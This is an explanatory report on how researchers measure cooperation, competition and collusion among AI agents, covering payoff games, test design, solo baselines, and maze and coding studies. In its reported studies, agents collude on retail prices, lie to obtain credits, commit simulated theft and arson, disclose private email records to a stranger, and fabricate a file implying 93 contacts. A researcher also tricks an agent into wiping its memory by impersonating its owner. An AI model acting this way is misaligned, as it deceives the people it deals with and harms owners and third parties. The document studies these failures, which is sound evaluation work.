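# Measuring how AI agents cooperate and compete with each other and with people

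## What is measured: cooperation, competition, coordination and collusion

An AI agent is software, built around a large language model, that decides for itself what steps to take towards a goal people have set, and takes them. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses roughly this definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), adding that an agent, unlike a program that answers one question and stops, revises its plan based on the results of its past actions. Agents write software, buy stock, negotiate and answer customers, and they increasingly do so alongside other agents, some with the same owner and some with different owners. Agents that adapt to one another form a multi-agent system.

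Measuring how AI agents behave with other agents and with people is a young branch of AI evaluation, and developers still mostly test one system at a time. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that, as of August 2026, the system cards developers publish with new models contained one multi-agent test, a simulated vending-machine business called Vending-Bench Arena, plus some basic ones for Anthropic's Opus 5.

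An agent's score on a solitary task depends on the agent and the task, but when other agents or people are involved, the score also depends on who they are. *Game Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a traveler who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, one carries a 10% risk from falling rocks, and one carries a 20% risk from cobras. A traveler alone should take the safe bridge. Now suppose an armed pursuer is on the far bank and will catch the traveler only if she waits at the bridge the traveler chooses. She will expect the traveler to take the safe bridge, so the traveler might do better to risk the rocks, but she can work that out too. The best choice can no longer be found by comparing the bridges alone. Similarly, a tester who reports an agent's score without identifying the other participants has left out part of the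 result.

### Three small games

Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. A "game" is any situation involving such choices, and a payoff table is the shortest way to write one down. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the row player's payoff followed by the column player's.

Suppose two delivery robots meet in a corridor and want only to get past each other.

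| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game with fully shared interests. It has two good solutions, and the only difficulty is settling on the same one. Both are Nash equilibria, which means that no player can do better by changing only its own choice. One honest message is enough to solve the game, because neither robot has a reason to lie about which side it will take.

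The pursuit at the river, cut down to two equally sound bridges, is a zero-sum game. Whatever one side gains the other loses.

| | Pursuer waits north | Pursuer waits south |
|---|---|---|
| **Fugitive crosses north** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Fugitive crosses south** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would have done better by going to the other bridge. The solution is to toss a coin, which gives the fugitive an average of 0 against any pursuer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that this guarantee lets a developer build a strong player for two-player zero-sum games without knowing the opponent. The corridor game offers no similar guarantee, because even an agent that keeps left perfectly will fail to coordinate with one that keeps right.

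Most real interactions fall between these extremes. They are mixed-motive settings, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gave 25 language models the payoffs below.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
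| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player defects by choosing the move that gives it a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but lowers the other's payoff. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, so it is stable, but it has the lowest joint payoff (the sum of what the players get) at 2, compared with 5 when one exploits the other and 6 when both cooperate. A setting with this structure, where each player gains by defecting but all do worse if all defect, is called a social dilemma.

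Talk helps much less here than in the corridor, because each player still gains by breaking a promise to cooperate. Game theorists call such unenforceable promises cheap talk. Playing many rounds changes the players' incentives, because a player can punish a defection in a later round.

Mutual cooperation has the highest joint payoff only because 3 + 3 is more than 5 + 0. If the 5 were raised to 7, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but two players who took turns exploiting each other would earn 7 a round between them, against 6 for steady cooperation. A tester who counted cooperative moves would give the alternating pair a lower score even though it earned more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the condition that excludes this: the reward for mutual cooperation must be at least the average of the exploiter's and the victim's payoffs.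 This condition is worth checking before using any payoff table as a test.

### Cooperation is not coordination

Everyday speech and some papers blur the distinctions between these terms. Here, coordination means fitting one's actions to those of others, whether or not interests agree and whether or not anyone intended it. Cooperation means acting so that all the participants in question gain, even when one could gain more by acting otherwise. The robots in the corridor need only coordinate, but the prisoners have to cooperate, which requires each to give up a gain. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test for pairs of coding agents, instead defines cooperation as working towards a shared goal, possibly with altruistic help, and coordination as a capability. Competition means pursuing one's own result against others', which is what an agent's owner wants in a market or a chess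 match.

A model's score in cooperation games is poor evidence of how it will do in coordination games, and vice versa. Across Affonso's 38 games, the 25 models had fairly similar coordination scores, between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions of the prisoner's dilemma. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports that the older models Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but that the pattern reversed in coordination games where both players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one.

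In its recorded reasoning, GPT-5 Nano correctly identified defection as the dominant strategy, so its 1.5% cooperation rate is also no sign that it misunderstood the game. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes cooperative capability (what a system can do) from cooperative propensity (what it tends to do). A low cooperation rate in the dilemma is mostly evidence about propensity, while a low score in the corridor, where nobody has a motive to fail, points to limited capability.

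### Four quantities that come apart

"How well agents work together" can refer to at least four measures: the group's total result, one agent's result, one agent's contribution to the group, and the quality of the joint work.

Contribution is the hardest to define. It is usually measured with the Shapley value, which comes from a branch of game theory about dividing joint gains. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) explains it as the average value an agent adds across every team it could be part of. With two agents, the team can form in only two orders, so the Shapley value is the average of what the agent achieves alone and what it adds when it joins the other. The value can be negative, which *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) interprets as a sign that the agent's actions lower the system's performance.

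In an invented example, four agents each work through the same queue of software repairs, once alone and once with the same partner. The partner closes 40 repairs when working alone. A reviewer later checks how many of each pair's repairs still work.

| Agent | Closes alone | Group total (pair closes) | Own result (agent's share) | Contribution (Shapley value) | Quality (repairs that hold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
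| A | 60 | 90 | 30 | **55** | 70% |
| B | 30 | **100** | 45 | 45 | 60% |
| C | 50 | 70 | **50** | 40 | 80% |
| D | 30 | 80 | 40 | 35 | **90%** |

A's contribution is 55, the average of 60 (alone) and 90 − 40 = 50 (added to the partner). A different agent comes first in each of the last four columns. A contributes the most but has the lowest individual result, because it spent its time unblocking the partner, who closed 60 repairs instead of the usual 40. C has the highest individual result partly because it took the easy repairs and left the partner with 20. B's pair closes the most repairs, 100, but only 60 of them hold. D's pair closes 80, of which 72 hold.

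Contribution can be measured in more than one way. If the tester had subtracted the partner's solo 40 from each total, B would lead with 60 and A would have 50. The Shapley value also gives A credit for being able to do the job alone, which subtraction does not. It is reasonable to prefer either A or B, depending on whether the partner will always be there.

The same thing happens in real systems. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes an auction in which models of different sizes propose strategies, a jury of models scores them, and the winner does the task. In the version without a memory of past tasks, the largest model had the highest Shapley value throughout, even in settings where the auction selected another model more often. Much of its value came from its jury work, which a count of tasks won would not include.

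Methods for finding an agent's contribution generally rerun the system with parts altered, which *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes is expensive and unstable with language models. Ten agents can form 1,023 different teams, each of which may need its own run. Relying on the agents' own accounts of who did what is less expensive, but it has a problem that Anderson raises about training. Rewarding agents for apparent contribution encourages them to free-ride, claim credit deceptively, and hide their work so that others can't take credit for it.

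### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by asking whether the agents were supposed to cooperate, and how far their objectives agree.

Miscoordination is a failure to work together among agents that have the same objective. In one driving simulation, two copies of GPT-3.5 had to make way for an emergency vehicle, and without special training they failed in 2 of 40 runs. After one copy was trained on American rules (yield to the right) and the other on Indian rules (yield to the left), the pair failed in 31 of 40. Each model had learned a workable convention, but the two were incompatible. The model is old and the task is small, but the mechanism does not depend on either. CooperBench tests for the same kind of failure in programming, where pairs of agents did worse than one agent given the same work.

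Conflict, in their usage, is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting where some other outcome would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also outcomes where nobody is fighting, such as the prisoner's dilemma cell where both players get 1. Another example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If every assistant does this, nobody can get a table. The definition misses exploitation, which matters for scoring. The cell where A gets 5 and B gets 0 is not conflict, since any change that helps B leaves A worse off. An agent that lets itself be exploited every round therefore never shows up as a conflict, and the problem is visible only in the agent's own result.

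Collusion is unwanted cooperation, in which some participants coordinate at the expense of others or against the purpose of the system's owner. The classic case is sellers who act together to keep prices high. Participants can collude without exchanging messages, and when simple pricing programs do so, it may be hard to say that they intend to.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not extend this expectation to conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may do more damage. A newer model's good results on shared-goal tasks are therefore only weak evidence that it will avoid conflict and collusion.

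The scheme does not cover everything. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes an experiment in which one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as proof that the list had existed and been corrupted, and started trying to recover it, even though people kept telling them it had never existed. These agents had a common goal but followed one another too readily, a problem the Department classifies separately as propagation.

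### Why a high cooperation score is not good in itself

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, A and B could be shops that cooperate by keeping prices high and defect by undercutting each other. Moving from mutual undercutting to mutual high prices raises their joint payoff from 2 to 6. If this also costs their customers 5 (the 4 that the shops gain, plus 1 from purchases that people no longer make), then the same moves are worth +4 when the tester counts only the shops and −1 when the tester counts everybody.

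Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, had to distinguish coordination from collusion when they classified emails between agents in Vending-Bench Arena, where rival agents run vending machines at one location. They treat pooling an order to get a better price from a supplier as neutral, and agreeing on what to charge customers as collusion. One of their worked examples proposes both a joint order at $1.45 a can and a shared retail price of $3.00, and it counts as collusion because of the retail price. The reasoning is that these agents are tiny buyers for a large supplier but the only sellers to people who walk up to the machines. This convention is sensible for the simulation, but it would need rethinking for agents big enough to force down a supplier's prices.

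Both halves of that email require the ability to find a partner, see what it wants and propose terms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Back-fire Risks* describes several such abilities that can be used for good or harm. An agent that can bind itself to a peaceful agreement can also bind itself to a threat. Understanding what others think makes it easier to deceive them, and punishment can be used to maintain shared norms or to extort. The Foundation concludes that there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) notes that spontaneous cooperation among programs that learn independently harms consumers when the programs set prices, but is highly desirable when they route network traffic or share out resources. Some safety methods, such as having one AI system check another's work, also depend on agents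 not cooperating.

The tester has to decide before scoring whose gains count and what the owner wanted, because the transcript alone will not settle either question. Li and colleagues' scheme labels an agent "pro-competitive" if it refuses a price-fixing proposal and calls it anti-competitive. The same refusal would lower the agent's score on a scale that counted accepted proposals.

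## Choosing a setting in which cooperation can be seen

A tester first has to choose a setting in which the agents have something to gain from one another and a way to get it. Otherwise, a very cooperative agent will look the same as a selfish one. Existing settings fall roughly into four families, which the table lists from the most controlled to the closest to real use.

| Family | What the tester controls | What the tester can score | Main weakness |
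|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated payoff games | Payoffs, information, number of rounds | Every move, exactly | Few possible moves, and models may recognise the game |
| Conversations or stories run by a game master | The scene, private goals, number of turns | How far each side reached its goal, usually in a judge's opinion | Judges disagree |
| Shared work with a checkable product | The task, its division, the tools | Whether the product works | Participants usually want the same thing, so helping costs little |
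| Open-ended societies | Starting state, rules, tools | Logged acts, contacts, survival | Long runs with no agreed measure of success |

CoopEval, a set of social dilemmas, belongs to the first family, as does GovSim, in which agents draw on a common resource that they can exhaust. GovSim has few, fixed rules, so *Reproducibility Study*, by a different team, could rerun its experiments with newer small models such as Phi-4. In the second family, which includes Concordia, a program called the game master sets the scene and decides what each action leads to. This program is often a language model. CooperBench, in which coding agents work in pairs, is an example of shared work.

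The case for open-ended societies is that agents in real workplaces face group pressures that short tests leave out. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* cites recent work on "open-world evaluations" that calls for long runs in rich environments for this reason.

### What the setting has to contain

A test of cooperation needs an outcome that is better for everyone than acting alone, because otherwise refusing to cooperate is correct. It also needs to give an agent some reason not to aim for that outcome, or it will measure coordination or competence instead.

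*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) builds a small economy in which agents have both shared and conflicting interests. Five agents try to last 30 rounds on a budget of energy. They use energy for every token (a word or part of a word) they generate, and earn it by answering multiple-choice questions worth 200, 500 or 800. An agent that runs out stops, and only a donation can restart it. One call to a model uses 0.015 × tokens × the square root of the model's size in billions of parameters, so 2,000 tokens use 60 for a model of size 4 and 90 for one of size 9. The agents can all gain by answering different questions, because two that solve the same 500-point question get 250 each, while two that solve separate 500-point questions get 500 each. Their interests conflict over donations, which help the recipient but leave the donor with less energy.

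Outcomes in this economy are easy to check, because the questions have known answers and energy is a running total. They are harder to check in *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), an early test in which two agents play characters with private goals. In one example, the seller of an antique chair listed at $100 wants $90 for it, and the buyer wants to pay $80. The example gives no price at which either would rather walk away, so nobody can calculate whether a sale at $85 is good for both. GPT-4 or a person has to rate from 0 to 10 how far each side reached its goal, and the human raters agreed only moderately across the test's seven scales. The models tested are long out of date (GPT-4 did worse than people on the hardest scenarios), but testers can still use the format of private goals and a turn limit.

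Instructions can spoil an otherwise good setting. Huxiu's *239个AI Agent在加州社区实验四周并形成自组织社交与章程* (2026), a Chinese news article, cites a review of 576 simulations of agent groups. Models could guess the purpose of the study in 65.2% of the simulations, and 50.6% of the prompts contained constraining instructions. Some group effects disappeared or reversed in reruns. A model that recognises a cooperation study may produce whatever behaviour the researchers seem to want. One easy check is to show the prompt to the same model in a fresh session and ask what the experiment is about.

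An instruction can also ask for the behaviour directly. Hansen and colleagues told agents to maximize either their own energy or the total energy of all agents. With the group goal, agents started donating to restart others, sometimes running out of energy themselves. This is good evidence that agents can act on a group goal even when it leaves them worse off, but weak evidence of what they would do unprompted. The competitive condition is more informative about unprompted behaviour. In that condition, agents rarely chose sabotage when it was available, though some of their advice to each other was self-serving.

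### Two assistants arrange a meeting

Suppose a tester wants to know how well two assistants with different owners arrange a meeting. It is better to give each owner a private value for every slot than to check only whether the assistants booked a meeting, since almost any free slot would pass that check. This invented example shows such values.

| Outcome | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Joint score |
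|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 9 | −5 (misses another appointment) | 0 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 3 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 6 | 7 | **1** |
| Thursday | 3 | 8 | 0.78 |
| Friday | 3 | 3 | 0.22 |
| No meeting | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The joint score is the gain over having no meeting, as a share of the largest possible gain. No meeting is worth 4 in total, Tuesday is worth 11, and Wednesday is worth 13, so Tuesday scores (11 − 4) / (13 − 4) = 0.78.

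Each assistant sees only its own owner's values and calendar. Both owners gain from any slot between Tuesday and Friday, but of these Ana prefers Tuesday and Ben prefers Thursday. Ana's assistant could claim that she is busy every day except Tuesday. If Ben's assistant believes this, it should accept Tuesday, because Ben then gets 3 instead of the 2 he gets without a meeting. Ana gets 8 instead of the 6 she would get on Wednesday. Ben's assistant can make the same false claim about Thursday. If both lie, they find no common slot and each owner gets 2. Each side gains by lying if it expects the other to be honest, but honesty is still the better reply to a liar (3 against 2), so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

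The tester can check such claims against the calendar without a judge. False claims, double bookings and each owner's result need their own columns because the joint score doesn't show them. For example, the joint score is 0 whether the agents agree on Monday or schedule no meeting, but Ben misses an appointment only if they agree on Monday.

The score also needs a baseline. Picking one of the four shared free slots at random averages 0.69 here, and always taking the earliest scores 0.78, so an average of 0.75 would not be evidence of cooperation. A real test would use many calendars, vary when the best slot falls, and report the scores of these two rules on the same calendars.

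An instruction such as "find a time this week for Ana to meet Ben" is enough, ideally given among other errands. "Work with Ben's assistant to find the time that suits them both" tells the assistant to cooperate, which is the behavior being measured. This second wording is still worth running as a separate condition, because an assistant that succeeds only with it can cooperate but doesn't do so by default.

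### Who knows what, who can talk, and for how long

If both assistants could see both columns, they would no longer have to find out what the other side wants, only agree on how to share the gain. Comparing the two versions helps show which of these steps failed. Zhou and colleagues vary what agents know about each other according to their relationship. Friends see everything in each other's profiles except secrets, acquaintances see some basic facts, and strangers see nothing.

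The communication channels available to agents also affect their behaviour. Hansen and colleagues removed the phase in which agents advise one another and found that the advice had supported coordination and more ambitious choices of question. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) gave 50 agents a public feed, private messages and group workspaces, but no task. When the agents had only the public feed, they formed larger cliques and more lasting pairs. Removing a channel to simplify the logs may therefore change the behaviour under study.

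Adding participants makes a test more realistic but harder to follow. Two agents form one pair, ten form 45 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. A tester can read everything two agents write to each other, but with fifty, the tester has to rely on counts or have another model read the messages.

The length of a test can reverse its result. Almost all of the 50 agents were in contact with others in the first hours, but after 65 hours the core of the network had shrunk to a few pairs. The population would have looked sociable in a one-hour test but divided into closed partnerships in a three-day one. Zhou and colleagues stop at 20 turns because people can normally finish most of the tasks by then, which is sensible for a single conversation. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) links many such conversations and finds that agents with a simple memory get worse at reaching their goals over successive episodes.

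Memory also changes how an agent behaves in a test. When Alisch and colleagues swapped accumulated memories between agents, the recipient's measured behaviour moved about 60% of the way towards the donor's, slightly more than when they swapped the written personalities. Testing an agent with an empty memory may therefore poorly predict how the same agent will behave after a week of work. These choices also affect one another, so it's best to change one at a time. Hansen and colleagues did this, using the same five random seeds in every condition so that the questions stayed the same.

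### What realism costs

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early society of language-model agents, a game town of 25 agents called Smallville that ran for two days of game time. The researchers told one agent that she wanted to throw a Valentine's Day party. Agents passed on invitations, asked each other out and turned up together, which shows that such agents can coordinate from a single prompt. The controlled part of the study tested whether agents behaved believably, by interviewing them and comparing versions without memory, reflection or planning. It didn't measure cooperation, and agents can be believable without being cooperative.

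The towns in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) offered far more behaviour to count. Five towns of ten agents each ran for up to 15 days, with identical roles, rules and starting conditions. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, theft and arson, which the rules prohibited. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's own account, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the rest comes from the paper.

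| Town | Crimes | Agents left, of 10 | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

Akkil and colleagues counted only successful crimes. For deception, they had a judge model flag suspicious statements and checked these against the records of credits, votes and actions. Only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town were confirmed, partly because the judge had flagged agents for truthfully reporting thefts. In the typical confirmed case, an agent begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. The Claude figure excludes 11 other flags for deceptions that the agents had declared as experiments.

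The Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) calls Claude "the safest" in its headline, but the paper explicitly declines to rank the models. Its figures come from one representative run per town, and it used cheaper models rather than each company's best. Any ranking also depends on the measure, since the Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. Crime totals are hard to compare because the towns lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's total is almost four times Grok's, but the Grok town lasted only about four days, and both had roughly 46 crimes a day. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes, but they were all gone within a week because they failed to maintain their energy supply. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, not 352.

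The most widely applicable claim from these towns is that agents pick up norms from their neighbours. Emergence AI writes that Claude agents, peaceful among themselves, adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The paper's evidence for this is three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. The evidence for improvement is stronger, since Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions among themselves and 0.4% in the mixed town. Both comparisons rest on single runs. Other events were anecdotes, such as an agent casting the deciding vote for its own removal, or another building a monument to agents that had died. The logs show that these events happened, but not why or how often they would happen again.

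*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) points out that a pattern in a simulated group does not identify the rule that produced it. To find out why the pattern appears, the tester has to change the suspected cause and see whether the pattern changes. To find out how often it appears, the tester has to repeat the run, which takes a lot of computing time. Alisch and colleagues ran their 50-agent world ten times from the same start, for about 700 hours in total on 32 high-end processors. Of 37 measures, 32 were stable across the runs. The same pairs of agents also formed lasting ties more often than chance and individual sociability would predict, but only in the main configuration and not with other models or sets of personalities. Since the agents had no goals, the study can show who kept talking to whom, but not whether anybody gained from it.

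Studying agents that serve real people shows real outcomes but leaves nothing to compare them with. Huxiu describes a temporary community in California where, in June 2026, 239 residents each had an agent looking for people they might like to meet. Over four weeks, the agents found 9,688 potential matches and suggested 572 meetings. Both people accepted in 147 cases (26%), but nobody knows how many of them would have met anyway. There are also anecdotes about a shared trip to the beach, a charter that the agents drafted for themselves, and agents making up details in personal profiles.

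Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, went furthest from the laboratory game. They gave six agents email accounts, access to live Discord chat servers and control of their own virtual machines, and had twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks, often trying to break them. The report describes eleven case studies and some failed attacks. Its stated aim was to establish that vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one case, not to estimate how often agents fail. In one case, a researcher got an agent to wipe its own memory files by taking the owner's display name and opening a new private channel. But several researchers had tried impersonation before and failed, and the team did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so there is no way to calculate a success rate.

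The study's numbers measure the size of individual incidents. For example, one agent disclosed 124 email records to a stranger, and two agents kept replying to each other for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. On a live server, it is easy to credit agents with something that people did, and the second experiment grew out of such a mistake. Two agents seemed to be stuck in a loop, and the alarmed owner took one of them down before the team learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

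Good cooperation is just as hard to identify there. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After their owner reminded them to check their email, both posted summaries in a shared channel, where Doug warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future. In another case, the same agents rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said the owner's account had been stolen. They backed each other's judgement and confirmed it by asking the account that the sender said was stolen. A simple count of shared warnings would have scored both cases as successes, although Doug's warning in the first gave Mira information it lacked, while in the second both agents relied on the same faulty check.

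## Comparing a team with one agent given the same work

Suppose two coding agents complete 28% of the jobs they share. That is a good result if one agent working alone completes 20% of the same jobs, and a bad one if it completes 48%. The missing number is the solo baseline, the score of one agent given all the work and information that the team would share. Without it, a tester can't tell whether a team failed because the jobs were hard or because its members got in each other's way. (Teams that include a person need other baselines too, since the person could also have done the job alone.)

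### Making the comparison fair

The work is the easiest thing to match between a team and a single agent. If two agents each add one feature to a program, the single agent should add both features to the same program with the same tools.

Matching the information that the team and the single agent receive is easy to get wrong. If each of two agents sees half of a map, the single agent should get the same two halves. If it sees the whole map instead, the comparison mixes up the difficulty of piecing the halves together with the difficulty of doing so with another agent.

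Teams also tend to use more tokens, sometimes far more. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had single agents and teams of eight build and repair software, using three models and ten projects. They grouped related requirements into "contracts" and counted a contract only if the final shared version of the program passed all its tests.

| Set-up | Contracts completed | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
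| One agent | 8.2% | 3.4 million |
| Team of eight | 16.0% | 45.2 million |
| Team of eight, with a formula choosing routine actions | 14.1% | 4.3 million |
| The same, plus working rules that the team adopts for itself | 19.8% | 7.3 million |

The ordinary team completed almost twice as many contracts as the single agent, but used 13 times as many tokens. Those two rows don't show whether the team did better because it had eight agents or because it used more tokens. In the third row, a scoring formula picks the team's routine actions without calling the model, and the team still completes 14.1% of contracts with only 26% more tokens than the single agent. The team's advantage on these projects therefore probably doesn't come mainly from using more tokens, though some of it could come from the formula, which the single agent didn't have.

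A tester can give both sides the same token budget, or let the single agent use the team's budget for repeated attempts. An agent that succeeds 48% of the time would complete about 73% of jobs in two independent attempts (1 − 0.52²), if someone could tell which attempt worked. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent tends to fail again on the same jobs, so the true figure would be lower, though it could still be well above a pair's success rate.

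A team of two agents usually finishes sooner than one agent because the two can work in parallel, even if they use more tokens. An owner with a deadline might accept a somewhat lower success rate in exchange for that speed. Success rate doesn't measure speed, so it's best to report the hours separately.

### Absolute and relative gaps

The coordination gap is the solo baseline minus the team's score on the same work. It can be given in points or as a share of the baseline:

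- absolute gap = solo − team
- relative gap = (solo − team) / solo

Khatua and colleagues show why the difference between absolute and relative gaps matters. If one model's success rate drops from 50% alone to 30% in a pair, and another's drops from 80% to 60%, both have an absolute gap of 20 points. But the first model has lost 40% of its solo success rate (20/50), while the second has lost 25% (20/80). An owner can use the absolute gap to work out how many more jobs will fail, but the relative gap is better for comparing models of different strength.

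Both can mislead when the baseline is near either end of the scale. A model that completes 6% of jobs alone can't lose more than 6 points, however badly it works with others. Near the top of the scale, *DrugCoding* (2026), which presents an agent that writes programs for drug discovery, compared single-agent and multi-agent versions across seven model configurations. Single agents averaged 96.79% and teams 97.35%, so the gap was slightly negative. The gain came from GPT-5.6-Sol, which rose from 92.16% to 98.40%. The other six configurations were on average about 0.4 points worse as teams, so the overall average is a poor guide to whether a particular model does better in a team.

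### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, designed a test that separates the difficulty of a puzzle from the difficulty of solving it with a partner. A program generates a 6×6 maze in which about 30% of the cells are walls and the shortest route is usually seven to nine steps. It then makes two copies and hides roughly half the cells in each, so that the copies together show the full maze. There are three conditions:

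1. One agent sees the full maze.
2. One agent sees both half-hidden copies.
3. Two agents running the same model see one half-hidden copy each.

In the third condition, the agents write to each other for up to 50 turns. Both must agree on each move before it counts, they can make only one move at a time, and stepping into a wall ends the game. Nobody tells them how to describe the maze. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracts the agreed moves from the transcript. A program checks these moves against the real maze under many possible coordinate systems and keeps the most favourable interpretation.

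The drop from condition 1 to condition 2 comes from having to piece the information together, and the drop from 2 to 3 comes from having to do it with a partner. About a third of the 32 models did significantly worse when the maze came in two copies, and virtually all did significantly worse again when they had to solve it with a partner.

The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. If the shortest route is 8 steps and the agents stop 2 steps short, they get (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. If they wander off and end up 10 steps away, they get −0.25. This partial credit helps to distinguish weak models, but it's easy to misread as a success rate:

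| Two copies of | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Detours also don't lower the score. In one run, two Claude Opus 4.1 agents visited almost every open cell and used all 50 turns before they reached the goal, and they received the same score as if they had gone straight there.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest already did almost as well in pairs as alone. GPT-5 pairs kept this up on 8×8 and 10×10 mazes, and their few 6×6 runs marked as failures used a notation that the grading program didn't recognise. So the test is good evidence that a model can solve mazes well alone but badly in a pair, but not that this gap is permanent. The gap was especially large for small models trained to imitate larger ones (distilled models). GPT-5-nano, for example, averaged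 only 0.38 in pairs.

Part of the measured gap has causes other than poor collaboration. Claude Sonnet 4 agents sometimes split up to explore the maze separately, which the rules arguably allowed, but they scored lower because the grader couldn't follow it. Solo agents also got a chance to review their answer before submitting it. But Davidson and colleagues found that pairs rarely failed by running out of turns, and that their conversations were short enough for the models to handle.

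#### The failure over coordinates

One exchange between two Grok-3 agents shows how a pair can fail even when each agent can read its own map. The first agent listed cells as (row, column) without saying so, and the second used (column, row). The start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) look the same in both systems, so nothing revealed the mismatch.

The first agent proposed moving right to the cell it called (1, 2), which was open. The second agent's map showed a wall directly below the start, which it also called (1, 2), so it objected. The first agent then apologised for its correct suggestion, decided that a wall on either map must be a wall, and agreed to move down, where the wall actually was. Checking each other's statements didn't help, because both agents had reported the same label for different places. They needed one sentence at the start defining the coordinates.

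#### Who speaks first

o3 and GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 together when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. Two copies of o3 scored 0.88, and two copies of GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.39.

The opening messages suggest why. o3 typically wrote out every cell it could see, defined its coordinates and asked for the cells it was missing. GPT-4.1-mini tended to describe the area around the start and suggest a move. When GPT-4.1-mini went first, o3 partly copied this style, finding its way one step at a time instead of exchanging maps. Testing two different agents in only one order can therefore make the pair look considerably better or worse than it is.

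Davidson and colleagues used this in a method they call relay inference, where a strong model starts the conversation and a weaker, cheaper one takes over. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. o3 had seen only its own half of the maze, so it couldn't have passed on a solution. Bringing o3 in after two weak models had talked for several turns helped less.

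I put more weight on the relay result than on the study's statistics about conversations, because the relay experiment changes the opening and keeps the later participants the same. In the conversation statistics, pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75 and pairs that went step by step averaged 0.47, but stronger models also plan ahead more, and the labels came from models.

### Pairs of agents writing software

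CooperBench makes the same comparison on software, where, unlike in a small maze with one right answer, two pieces of work can each be fine and still not fit together. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Khatua and colleagues give each of two agents one feature to add to the same starting code. Each agent sees only its own assignment and works on a separate copy of the code, but the two can message each other at any time. The researchers made sure the features were compatible by writing and testing a joint solution for every group of features. But the features overlap, and the researchers' own separate solutions conflict in 77% of tasks.

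When both agents finish, a program tries to merge their changes in the standard way. If this doesn't produce working code, the program keeps both sides of every conflict, and then a small model cleans up trivial clashes such as different indentation. The task counts as a success only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. In the solo baseline, one agent gets both assignments.

The paper puts the success rate of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs at about 25%. Its detailed counts allow a more exact comparison:

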